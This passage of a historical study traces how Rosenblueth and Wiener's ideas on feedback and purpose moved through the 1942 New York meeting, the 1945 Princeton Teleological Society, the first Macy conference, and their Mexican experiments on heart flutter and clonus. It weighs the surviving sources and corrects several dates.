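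But McCulloch adds that he and Rosenblueth then tried to persuade Fremont-Smith to hold a series of meetings that would spread these ideas to people who could use them. The society's history mentions only McCulloch and Bateson as pressing for a sequel. If McCulloch is right, Rosenblueth helped to start the later Macy conferences as well as speaking at them. He had also introduced McCulloch to Wiener, in 1940 or 1941 by McCulloch's guess.

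Historians have not found much more about the talk. Mai Sugimoto's *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a Japanese-language study from Kyoto University of how Wiener's plans for cybernetics changed, draws on the papers of Wiener, von Neumann and Fremont-Smith. But Sugimoto takes the statement that Rosenblueth spoke on behalf of all three men from an earlier history by Steve Heims, and the document she uses from Fremont-Smith's papers concerns a later conference. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), Heims says he contacted as many participants as he could, but most were no longer alive. He also concentrated on the social scientists and psychiatrists, so his book is less helpful on Rosenblueth, who was a physiologist.

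The firm facts about the May 1942 meeting are details that a foundation's paperwork would record, such as the dates, the two topics and the guest list. None of these accounts quotes a transcript of Rosenblueth's talk or a letter from someone who had just heard it. The closest thing to a record of what he said is the January 1943 paper, and the stories of how the audience reacted to his talk are all later memories.

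According to the society, Mead was so absorbed in Rosenblueth's lecture that she did not notice she had broken a tooth. McCulloch instead places the incident at the Macy conferences of the later 1940s, where people shouted each other down and some left in tears, and says she broke the tooth "in the heat of battle". He writes that she "records" this, so he was apparently repeating something she had written. The most likely source is Mead's 1967 talk "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", which looked back on the early conferences and was published in 1968. That would make it her own story, told about 25 years after the 1942 meeting. It is decent evidence that one of the early meetings excited her, but it gives little support to the claim that Rosenblueth's lecture was the reason.

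The society's history opens with a less well-supported account, in which Stafford Beer, a British writer on cybernetics and management, claims that cybernetics began in the early 1940s among scientists gathered in Mexico for war work. No participant describes such a gathering, and Rosenblueth did not leave Harvard for Mexico until 1944.

### Princeton and the Teleological Society

The next meeting came about because of computers. In 1943 McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published a paper that treated nerve cells as switches that either fire or don't, and showed that networks of them could carry out logical operations. The mathematician John von Neumann, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, read it around the time he was getting involved in designing high-speed computers, and it led him to think that a brain and a computer might be similar. Pitts had meanwhile come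 to Boston, met Rosenblueth and Wiener, and gone to work with Wiener at MIT.

In October 1944 Wiener proposed a meeting on computing, communication engineering, prediction and control. He organised it with von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who was building a large automatic calculator at Harvard. Sugimoto quotes their letter of 28 December 1944 to Herman Goldstine, the army's representative on the computer project. In it they tentatively called the group the Teleological Society and defined teleology as the study of purpose in conduct. The members would ask how people and animals realise purposes, and how mechanical and electrical devices can imitate them. This is very close to the programme of the 1943 paper.

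Sugimoto lists the people who came to the only meeting of the Teleological Society: von Neumann, Goldstine, Leland Cunningham, W. Edwards Deming, E. H. Vestine and S. S. Wilks from the computing side; McCulloch, Pitts and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó; and Wiener. Rosenblueth was absent and Bigelow is not on the list, so two of the three men who wrote the paper on teleology seem to have missed the meeting.

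No minutes survive. Wiener says that the physiologists jointly presented their problems and the computer designers explained their methods and aims. McCulloch remembered that he and Lorente de Nó were given a puzzle in which the Allies had captured two sealed boxes from the Germans, with the inputs and outputs labelled. The first box had exploded when someone opened it, and the two men had to say how to find out what the second one did.

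Wiener, who had been snoring, got up and answered that one could feed in one frequency after another and record the output, but that it would be better to feed in white noise, which contains all frequencies at once. Von Neumann disagreed. As McCulloch understood him, he thought that a machine or a person may respond only to certain patterns, so the test signal has to resemble one of them. If tested with noise, such a box might appear to do nothing.

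The puzzle is a behaviouristic study in exactly the sense of the 1943 paper, since nobody may look inside the box. It also gives Galison some support, because the unknown system in this discussion between engineers and physiologists was still an enemy's. But it does not involve a goal or the correction of an error, and neither did most of what the group planned next. On 12 January von Neumann sent the participants four proposed lines of research: filtering and prediction, fast computing for statistics, fast computing for differential equations, and neurology.

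### When the Princeton meeting took place

The meeting took place on 6 and 7 January 1945. Wiener's book puts it about a year too early, in the late winter of 1943–1944. McCulloch gives the same date, but he refers to Wiener's account and probably took the date from it. The letters about the meeting that Sugimoto cites support the 1945 date, and an error in one date could not produce their sequence: Wiener's proposal in October 1944, the invitation of 28 December, von Neumann's follow-up of 12 January 1945, Wiener's letters of 24 January and von Neumann's letter to Wiener of 1 February.

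There was probably only one meeting, rather than one each winter. Wiener's description closely matches the January 1945 meeting. He names Goldstine among the computer designers, Lorente de Nó and McCulloch as the physiologists, and Pitts and von Neumann among the mathematicians, and he remembers that Aiken could not come. Aiken is also missing from Sugimoto's list, although he had signed the invitation. The organisers would hardly have offered the society as a tentative new idea in December 1944 if the same people had already met in Princeton the winter before. According to Sugimoto, the group did not meet again, because von Neumann turned down an offer from MIT.

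The corrected date weakens Wiener's explanation for Rosenblueth's absence. Wiener says it was impossible to have him because he "had just accepted an invitation" to head the physiology laboratories of the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City. That would fit the winter of 1943–1944, when Rosenblueth was about to leave Harvard. By January 1945 he had already moved, so a job he had only just accepted was not the reason. Distance and the difficulty of wartime travel may well have kept him away. Perhaps Wiener remembered that the move was recent and unconsciously dated the meeting earlier to fit. The letters Sugimoto quotes don't show whether anyone invited Rosenblueth.

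Wiener wanted Rosenblueth in the group. On 24 January he wrote to him that the meeting had been a great success. He said everyone was convinced that the engineering and the neurology were essentially one subject, and that they should turn their ideas into a permanent programme of research. If the scheme got going, he wrote, he would not be satisfied unless Rosenblueth and Bigelow were part of it.

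Wiener wrote to von Neumann on the same day to complain that none of the four projects would study how to get from a computing machine to a control machine, which he considered one of the most important parts of the whole plan. A computer that controls something has to turn continuous measurements into numbers, turn its results back into the movement of a shaft, and then detect how far the shaft has actually moved. For this last step Wiener wanted feedback from what he called a "quasi-proprioceptor". The computer would use this feedback as the brain uses feedback from a reaching hand. Wiener was trying to restore the feedback loop that Rosenblueth had presented in New York, which the Princeton plans had almost left out.

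### The first Macy conference

McCulloch had been asking for a follow-up to the 1942 meeting since it ended. Bateson, who had spent part of the war in the Pacific, began asking for one as soon as the war was over. By then Fremont-Smith was arranging a conference with McCulloch as chairman. The original plan was to invite biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, but Bateson persuaded Fremont-Smith to invite social scientists too.

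The conference met in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946 under the title "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". Sugimoto mistakenly dates it to March 1945, two months after the Princeton meeting. The conference manuscript she cites is dated 1946, and the library record of McCulloch's *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1*, a 27-page document on the same event, gives the same year. The error undermines her suggestion that von Neumann was still writing his June 1945 report on the EDVAC computer when he spoke at the conference. It does not affect her dating of the Princeton meeting, which she supports with letters dated to the day.

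Her summary of the manuscript is still the most detailed account of the first day's talks. Von Neumann opened by comparing computers with the nervous system and vacuum tubes with nerve cells. He remarked once that the group was interested in complicated purposive mechanisms, but said nothing more about purpose or feedback. Lorente de Nó then spoke about the electrical properties of nerve cells.

In the afternoon Wiener talked about automata. He said that old clockwork figures could not sense anything, but that new devices such as anti-aircraft controls had sense organs. He distinguished feedback that keeps a machine steady from feedback that takes it to a goal, and stressed the second kind because animals also show it. Later he argued that control engineering is really communication engineering, since the signal that guides a machine needs very little power. He also argued that the field's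 basic concept is the message.

Rosenblueth spoke next. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* summarises his talk as covering purposive behaviour and teleological mechanisms, along the lines of his 1942 talk. According to Sugimoto, he applied Wiener's definition of feedback to cases from neurophysiology, including diseases such as nystagmus, an involuntary to-and-fro movement of the eyes. He may have done both, but Sugimoto's account is the better evidence because she worked from the manuscript and the society worked from later books. Rosenblueth had presented the whole framework by himself in 1942, but if Sugimoto is right, his role had changed by 1946, when Wiener explained the framework and Rosenblueth supplied the medical examples.

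Wiener and McCulloch later disagreed about what the conference was like. According to McCulloch, Wiener described it as largely didactic papers by people who had been at Princeton. McCulloch replied that there were no papers at all, and that everyone who tried to speak was challenged again and again. He recalled Wiener loudly asking to finish his sentence. The manuscript supports Wiener's claim that there were prepared talks, though McCulloch may have meant written papers, and nobody disputes that speakers were interrupted. But Wiener's description doesn't fit Rosenblueth, who gave one of the main talks and had not been at Princeton.

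Of the 21 core members the society lists, Frank, Mead, Bateson, Kubie, McCulloch and Rosenblueth had attended the 1942 meeting, and Fremont-Smith had organised it. Wiener, von Neumann, Pitts, Lorente de Nó and McCulloch had attended the Princeton meeting. McCulloch is the only one certain to have attended both. Sugimoto also lists Lorente de Nó as a participant in 1942, but the guest list does not include him.

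The 1942 meeting gave the first Macy conference its sponsor, its organiser, the social scientists' interest and the subject in its title. Sugimoto says that Fremont-Smith called the conference to develop the discussion Rosenblueth had started in 1942. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch likewise wrote that the 1943 paper "heralded such discussions as we hear these days". Von Neumann came through Princeton, as did the discussion of computers and their comparison with brains, which took up the opening morning. The American Society for Cybernetics argues that the Macy conferences amplified cybernetics rather than creating it, because its basic agenda was already recognisable in 1942. This is fair for feedback and purpose, but the 1942 agenda did not include computers.

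Wiener was already looking for an idea that would unite both parts. Some months after the conference McCulloch sent the members a paper by Wiener, "Time, Communication, and the Nervous System", which makes communication the unifying idea and gives only a little space to feedback and its diseases. Sugimoto sees this as the end of a gradual shift in Wiener's thinking, from feedback to control and then to communication. The shift was probably more in what he chose to emphasise in public, since his secret report of February 1942 had already treated control signals as messages. The part of the subject that Rosenblueth had brought to New York now had a smaller place in Wiener's general theory, just as the two men were taking it into the laboratory in Mexico.

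## The experiments in Mexico and Wiener's account of 1948

Wiener and Rosenblueth had regarded the 1943 paper as only a programme for experiments, which they began to carry out in Mexico City. Rosenblueth had planned for this before he left Harvard. When Ignacio Chávez invited him to run the physiology laboratory of the new Instituto Nacional de Cardiología, he asked Chávez to make it possible for Cannon and Wiener to do research there. Guzik Glantz reports that Chávez gladly agreed.

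The institute opened in April 1944. Its architect had designed a spacious laboratory, but Rosenblueth started with three small rooms in the basement. Harvard Medical School gave him some apparatus, and his colleague Juan García Ramos fetched more from old warehouses by motorcycle. In 1945 the Mexican Mathematical Society invited Wiener to a meeting in Guadalajara, and he came that year and stayed for about ten weeks.

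### Waves in heart muscle

Their first joint project, which was not about feedback, was to compare the muscle contractions of an epileptic seizure with the spasm, beat and fibrillation of the heart. They had already discussed the plan with Cannon, who visited Rosenblueth in Mexico that year and died in October. Heart muscle conducts impulses, as nerve does, and Wiener says the joins and crossings of its fibres were simpler to deal with than the synapse, the junction between nerve cells.

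In the model, a fibre is always resting, firing or recovering. A resting fibre fires when a neighbour excites it, then can't fire again until it has recovered. A wave of activity therefore leaves a band of recovering fibres behind it and can't turn back. When two waves meet head-on, both stop, because each runs into fibres still recovering from the other.

Suppose that the muscle surrounds an obstacle that doesn't conduct, such as a scar. A stimulus on one side normally sends a wave each way round the obstacle, and the two waves meet on the far side and vanish. But if one of them dies early, perhaps because the fibres on its side are still recovering, the other can travel the whole way round. It can keep circling only if its starting point has recovered by the time it returns. If $L$ is the length of the path, $v$ the speed of the wave and $T$ the recovery time, the condition is

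$$L > vT$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wave travels at 50 centimetres a second and the fibres take 0.2 seconds to recover, so that $vT$ is 10 centimetres. On a path of 12 centimetres, the wave returns after 0.24 seconds, when the fibres have recovered, and goes round again, about 250 times a minute. On a path of 8 centimetres, it returns after 0.16 seconds, before they have recovered, and dies out. If damage slowed the wave to 30 centimetres a second, $vT$ would fall to 6 centimetres and the 8-centimetre path would be long enough to keep the wave going.

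This is an explanation of flutter, a fast and regular disturbance of the heartbeat. McCulloch summarised it at the last Macy conference as a disturbance that runs round an area it cannot cross and so cannot stop itself. In fibrillation, the disturbance wanders along paths that keep changing because earlier activity has shifted the thresholds of the fibres. Wiener and Rosenblueth approached fibrillation through the statistics of random nets of fibres, and Wiener claimed only "a certain possible understanding" of it.

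Physiologists had already demonstrated such waves in jellyfish in 1908 and, in 1914, in rings of muscle cut from the hearts of fish and turtles. Wiener and Rosenblueth added the mathematics. Wiener's name comes first on their paper, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that he did most of the theory.

Wiener's footnote dates the paper to 1948, but this must be a mistake, because he signed the introduction in November 1947 and describes the paper there as already published. Guzik Glantz gives 1946, which is also the year of the journal volume that Wiener cites.

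The heart model includes no goal or error correction. A fluttering heart repeats only because the wave returns to where it began, so the model could neither support nor weaken the 1943 account of purpose. The two men did conclude from this work that they could collaborate as they had hoped. By 1947 Wiener had admitted that the results needed considerable revision. Oliver Selfridge, a young mathematician at MIT, was revising the work on flutter, and Pitts had extended the statistical method to nets of nerve cells.

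### A reflex that hunts

Wiener returned to Mexico in the summer of 1946, and this time he and Rosenblueth chose a problem that directly involved feedback. They studied clonus, the rhythmic, involuntary contraction of a muscle under load.

Clonus comes from the stretch reflex. When a load stretches a muscle, sense organs in the muscle send impulses to the spinal cord, which sends impulses back, and the muscle contracts and reduces the stretch. This is negative feedback with a delay, because the impulses take time to travel and the muscle takes time to respond. A strong enough reflex should therefore make the muscle oscillate.

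They studied the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh, in cats. They first decerebrated each cat under ether, which removed the influence of the higher brain, and later cut the spinal cord at chest level. They detached the muscle, fixed it to a lever under known tension, and recorded either its force at a constant length or its movement under a constant load. An oscillograph recorded the electrical changes in the muscle at the same time. In many experiments they also gave strychnine, which strengthens reflexes.

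They then loaded the muscle until a tap would set off clonus. They recorded the condition of the cat, the load, and the frequency, size and base level of the oscillation, and analysed these as an engineer would analyse oscillation in a machine. They used L. A. MacColl's textbook on servomechanisms, published that year, as one of their guides.

The load affected the frequency much less than they had expected. If the leg had been bouncing like a weight on a spring, a heavier load should have slowed it. Instead, the frequency seemed to depend mainly on the properties of the reflex loop: the nerve to the muscle, the muscle itself, its sense organs, the nerve back to the spinal cord, and the synapse there.

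They calculated the frequency from measurements of how single pulses passed through the parts of the loop. Engineers can use such measurements to work out how much each part delays an oscillation, and so find the frequency at which the oscillation returns at the right moment to sustain itself. In the simplest case, this happens when the correction arrives half a cycle late. For example, a total lag of 36 milliseconds would give a cycle of 72 milliseconds, or about 13.9 oscillations a second. The 36 milliseconds is an illustration worked backwards from their answer, and would have to include the muscle's slow response as well as the impulses' travel time.

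Their theory predicted about 13.9 oscillations a second. The rates they observed ranged from 7 to 30 but were usually between 12 and 17. Wiener wrote that "under the circumstances, this agreement is excellent."

### Why they used logarithms

The engineers' method works for linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output and the effects of separate inputs add together. The reflex loop was not even roughly linear when Wiener and Rosenblueth measured activity by the number of impulses per second in the nerve to the muscle. It came much closer when they used the logarithm of that number.

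One reason was the shape of the oscillation. A linear system that oscillates steadily should produce a sine wave. The number of impulses did not vary in this way, but its logarithm nearly did.

They also had a physiological reason to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Inhibition in the spinal cord seemed to multiply activity by a fraction, whereas a linear theory would need it to subtract a fixed amount. If one inhibiting influence halves 100 impulses to 50 and another halves them again to 25, the successive drops are 50 and 25, but the logarithm falls by about 0.30 each time. Wiener traced this multiplication to the synapse, where a nerve cell fires only if enough impulses arrive within a short time. He argued that such a cell multiplies probabilities under suitable conditions. Logarithms cannot represent complete inhibition, because it multiplies activity by zero,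 and zero has no logarithm.

The base level and size of the oscillation also drifted slowly, and these changes were certainly not linear. Wiener and Rosenblueth proposed treating the loop's properties as constant during any short stretch of the oscillation, as physicists do for slowly changing systems. They thought a short loop of only two nerve cells set the timing of clonus, while slower processes higher in the nervous system, and drugs such as strychnine, could change how strongly the loop amplified its signals.

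### How much clonus proves

They presented these results at the Macy meeting in the autumn of 1946 and to the New York Academy of Sciences, but held back from publishing them because, Wiener says, they had worked too briefly and under too much pressure. They were repeating the experiments in 1947 to confirm the results, though he added that the outcome "might amount to a refutation".

They don't seem to have published the full report that Wiener said they were preparing. His footnote refers only to unpublished articles on clonus, and Guzik Glantz names no paper on the subject among the results of the collaboration. At the last Macy conference, in 1953, McCulloch called the analysis elegant, but referred his audience to what they had heard at a previous meeting.

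The published work narrowed to one part of the loop. *A Statistical Analysis of Synaptic Excitation*, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote with Pitts and García Ramos, appeared in 1949 and dealt with a subject Rosenblueth had studied at Harvard. McCulloch probably had this work in mind when he said they had found that the nerve cells in the simplest spinal reflex fall into three groups by threshold, two large and one smaller.

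So the evidence from clonus is Wiener's summary of preliminary results, and the agreement is less impressive than he suggests. The theory gives a single figure of 13.9, which can't explain why the rate was 7 in some cases and 30 in others. Predicting each cat's rate from measurements on the same cat would have been much more convincing, but Wiener doesn't say whether they did this or how many cats they used. They had also chosen the logarithmic scale partly because it suited the oscillations they wanted to explain.

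Still, the close match between the calculated and observed frequencies is some evidence that the loop produced the rhythm. A group of cells in the spinal cord might have produced it alone, and the load would hardly have affected the rhythm in that case either, but then the match would have been luck. The 1943 paper had offered only an analogy, whereas here the engineers' mathematics was used to calculate a frequency for a living nervous system, and the result was about right.

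McCulloch was less hopeful about the mathematics. He said in 1953 that the control loops in the nervous system had proved "extremely nonlinear" and that no simple general analysis would work for them. Wiener came to a similar view, writing in his 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* that the simple linear feedbacks of the early days had turned out to be far less linear than they first appeared.

Clonus is also weak evidence about purpose in the ordinary sense. By the 1943 definition a stretch reflex is teleological, since negative feedback controls it, but the cat has not decided to do anything. Once the experimenters had cut its spinal cord, its brain, including the cerebellum, could play no part in the movement of its leg, so the experiments could not test the paper's proposal about the cerebellum. To test it, Rosenblueth and Wiener would have needed to watch an animal with a damaged cerebellum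 reach for something. Clonus supports the claim that a feedback loop in the nervous system can fail in the way a servomechanism fails, but it does not show whether a person picking up a pencil uses the same kind of loop.

### The Rockefeller plan

The clonus work convinced the two men that they needed more time, so they went to the Rockefeller Foundation. They dealt there with Weaver, who had run the wartime gunnery programme, and Robert Morison, who was in charge of the medical sciences. Morison was very likely the Robert S. Morison who had belonged to Rosenblueth's dinner club at Harvard and worked in the physiology laboratory there. Each partner was therefore probably asking someone who knew his work well.

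According to Wiener, the plan was to run for five years. He would spend six months of every other year in Mexico, and Rosenblueth would spend six months of each year in between at MIT. They would do the experiments in Mexico, to avoid buying the same equipment twice and because the foundation funding them wanted to build up research centres in Latin America. The periods at MIT were for theory and for training newcomers in mathematics, engineering, biology and medicine, in keeping with the two men's old ideal of a team.

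The exchange was less equal in practice. Guzik Glantz (2014), in *Analogías entre hombre y máquina*, writes that the grant paid for Wiener's trips to Mexico but not for Rosenblueth's to MIT. She says the foundation wanted Rosenblueth to stay in Mexico, and cites a 1987 Harvard thesis on his career. Her account and Wiener's may be compatible, because he was writing in 1947 about what they had agreed to do and she described what the foundation paid for. The two men used about $10,000 of the $27,000 grant between 1947 and 1952, and then they and the foundation ended the project. The foundation gave Rosenblueth's own laboratory $103,000 between 1945 and 1955.

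They had also meant to write a book together. All that remains of it is a folder of mathematical notes on scraps of paper in Wiener's archive at MIT. Guzik Glantz gives two reasons why it was never finished, which seem to come from Wiener's autobiography. Wiener had his best ideas in the morning, while Rosenblueth started in the afternoon and worked into the night. Wiener also thought they had enough data to start writing, but Rosenblueth wanted more experiments.

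The second reason fits her other stories about Rosenblueth, who liked to say that the cat was the only one in his laboratory who was always right. It also suggests that Rosenblueth had wanted to hold back the clonus results, although Wiener's 1948 account presents the decision as joint.

### Credit in the 1948 introduction

Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* at the institute in Mexico. During his visit to France in the spring of 1947, a colleague introduced him to a publisher named Freymann, who asked him for the book. Wiener was especially pleased because Freymann was Mexican and much of the research had been done in Mexico. Rosenblueth was busy at the time with opening his new laboratory building. At the end of the introduction, Wiener thanks four people for helping to correct the manuscript, and Rosenblueth is not one of them. There is no sign that Rosenblueth wrote or edited any of the book,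 though he may have talked over every page with Wiener.

The dedication and the opening sentence, which describes the book as the outcome of a joint programme with Rosenblueth, suggest more collaboration than the rest of the introduction supports. Wiener is fairly careful to say whose the particular ideas were. He credits both men with the conviction that science should move into the gaps between fields, the wish for an institute, the decision to follow the 1943 paper with experiments, and the work on the heart and on clonus. He credits Rosenblueth alone with the insistence on properly trained teams, the answer about purpose tremor and the talk in New York.

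Wiener shares credit with Bigelow for the work on prediction, the idea that feedback is important in voluntary movement, and the treatment of control as a matter of messages. He claims as his own a 1940 memorandum on fast computing machines, and says that he, Claude Shannon and R. A. Fisher each arrived independently at the statistical measure of information. Several of the eight chapters of *Cybernetics* deal with computing machines, information, time, statistical mechanics or society, and owe little to his work with Rosenblueth.

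Wiener is vaguer about the field as a whole. He says that by about 1943 a group of scientists around Rosenblueth and himself had seen that communication, control and statistical mechanics formed one set of problems, in machines and in living tissue. He then says that "we" chose the name cybernetics, without saying who took part. His account makes Rosenblueth one of two leaders, but doesn't show that he contributed to the statistical side.

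The opening sentence of *Cybernetics* is best read as a statement about Wiener's partnership with Rosenblueth. Wiener could honestly feel that the book had grown out of their years of work together, even if most of its mathematics had not. In 1961 he called it "an intensely personal book" about the developments that had interested him.

### The warnings

The introduction ends with a warning about automatic factories, and here Wiener writes mainly as "I". He says he realised long before the bombing of Nagasaki that a fast computer with artificial sense organs and motors could run an assembly line without workers. He expected this new industrial revolution to devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions, as the first had devalued the human arm. Eventually a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He took the matter to one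 or two senior people in the CIO, an American federation of labour unions. They listened sympathetically, but neither he nor they could take it further.

Wiener writes that scientists are handing the new science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima", and that trying to suppress it would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He thinks scientists should explain it to the public and keep their own work to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. He has only "a very slight hope" that the benefits will outweigh the concentration of power.

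In these last passages Wiener changes from "I" to "we", meaning those who had contributed to cybernetics. Rosenblueth was one of them, but Wiener doesn't report his opinion or say he asked for it. Rosenblueth worked in physiology, a field Wiener recommended, but he had been doing so for some twenty years before Wiener gave his warning.

In her two studies, Guzik Glantz quotes no statement by Rosenblueth about automatic factories or weapons. The nearest thing to evidence of his views is his reluctance to take the post in Illinois. She doesn't say that he objected to its military aims, and losing his Mexican nationality would have been reason enough to hesitate.

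Rosenblueth took an interest in politics, and he and his friends often argued at his home about Mexico's problems and its science policy. After the massacre of student protesters at Tlatelolco on 2 October 1968, he decided that his birthday was really 1 October, although his birth certificate says 2 October. But the one remark on thinking machines that Guzik Glantz quotes, from a 1955 text on psychology and cybernetics, only defines what it means to mechanise a psychological process. Rosenblueth wrote that it means building a machine whose behaviour we would attribute to such a process if a person behaved that way.
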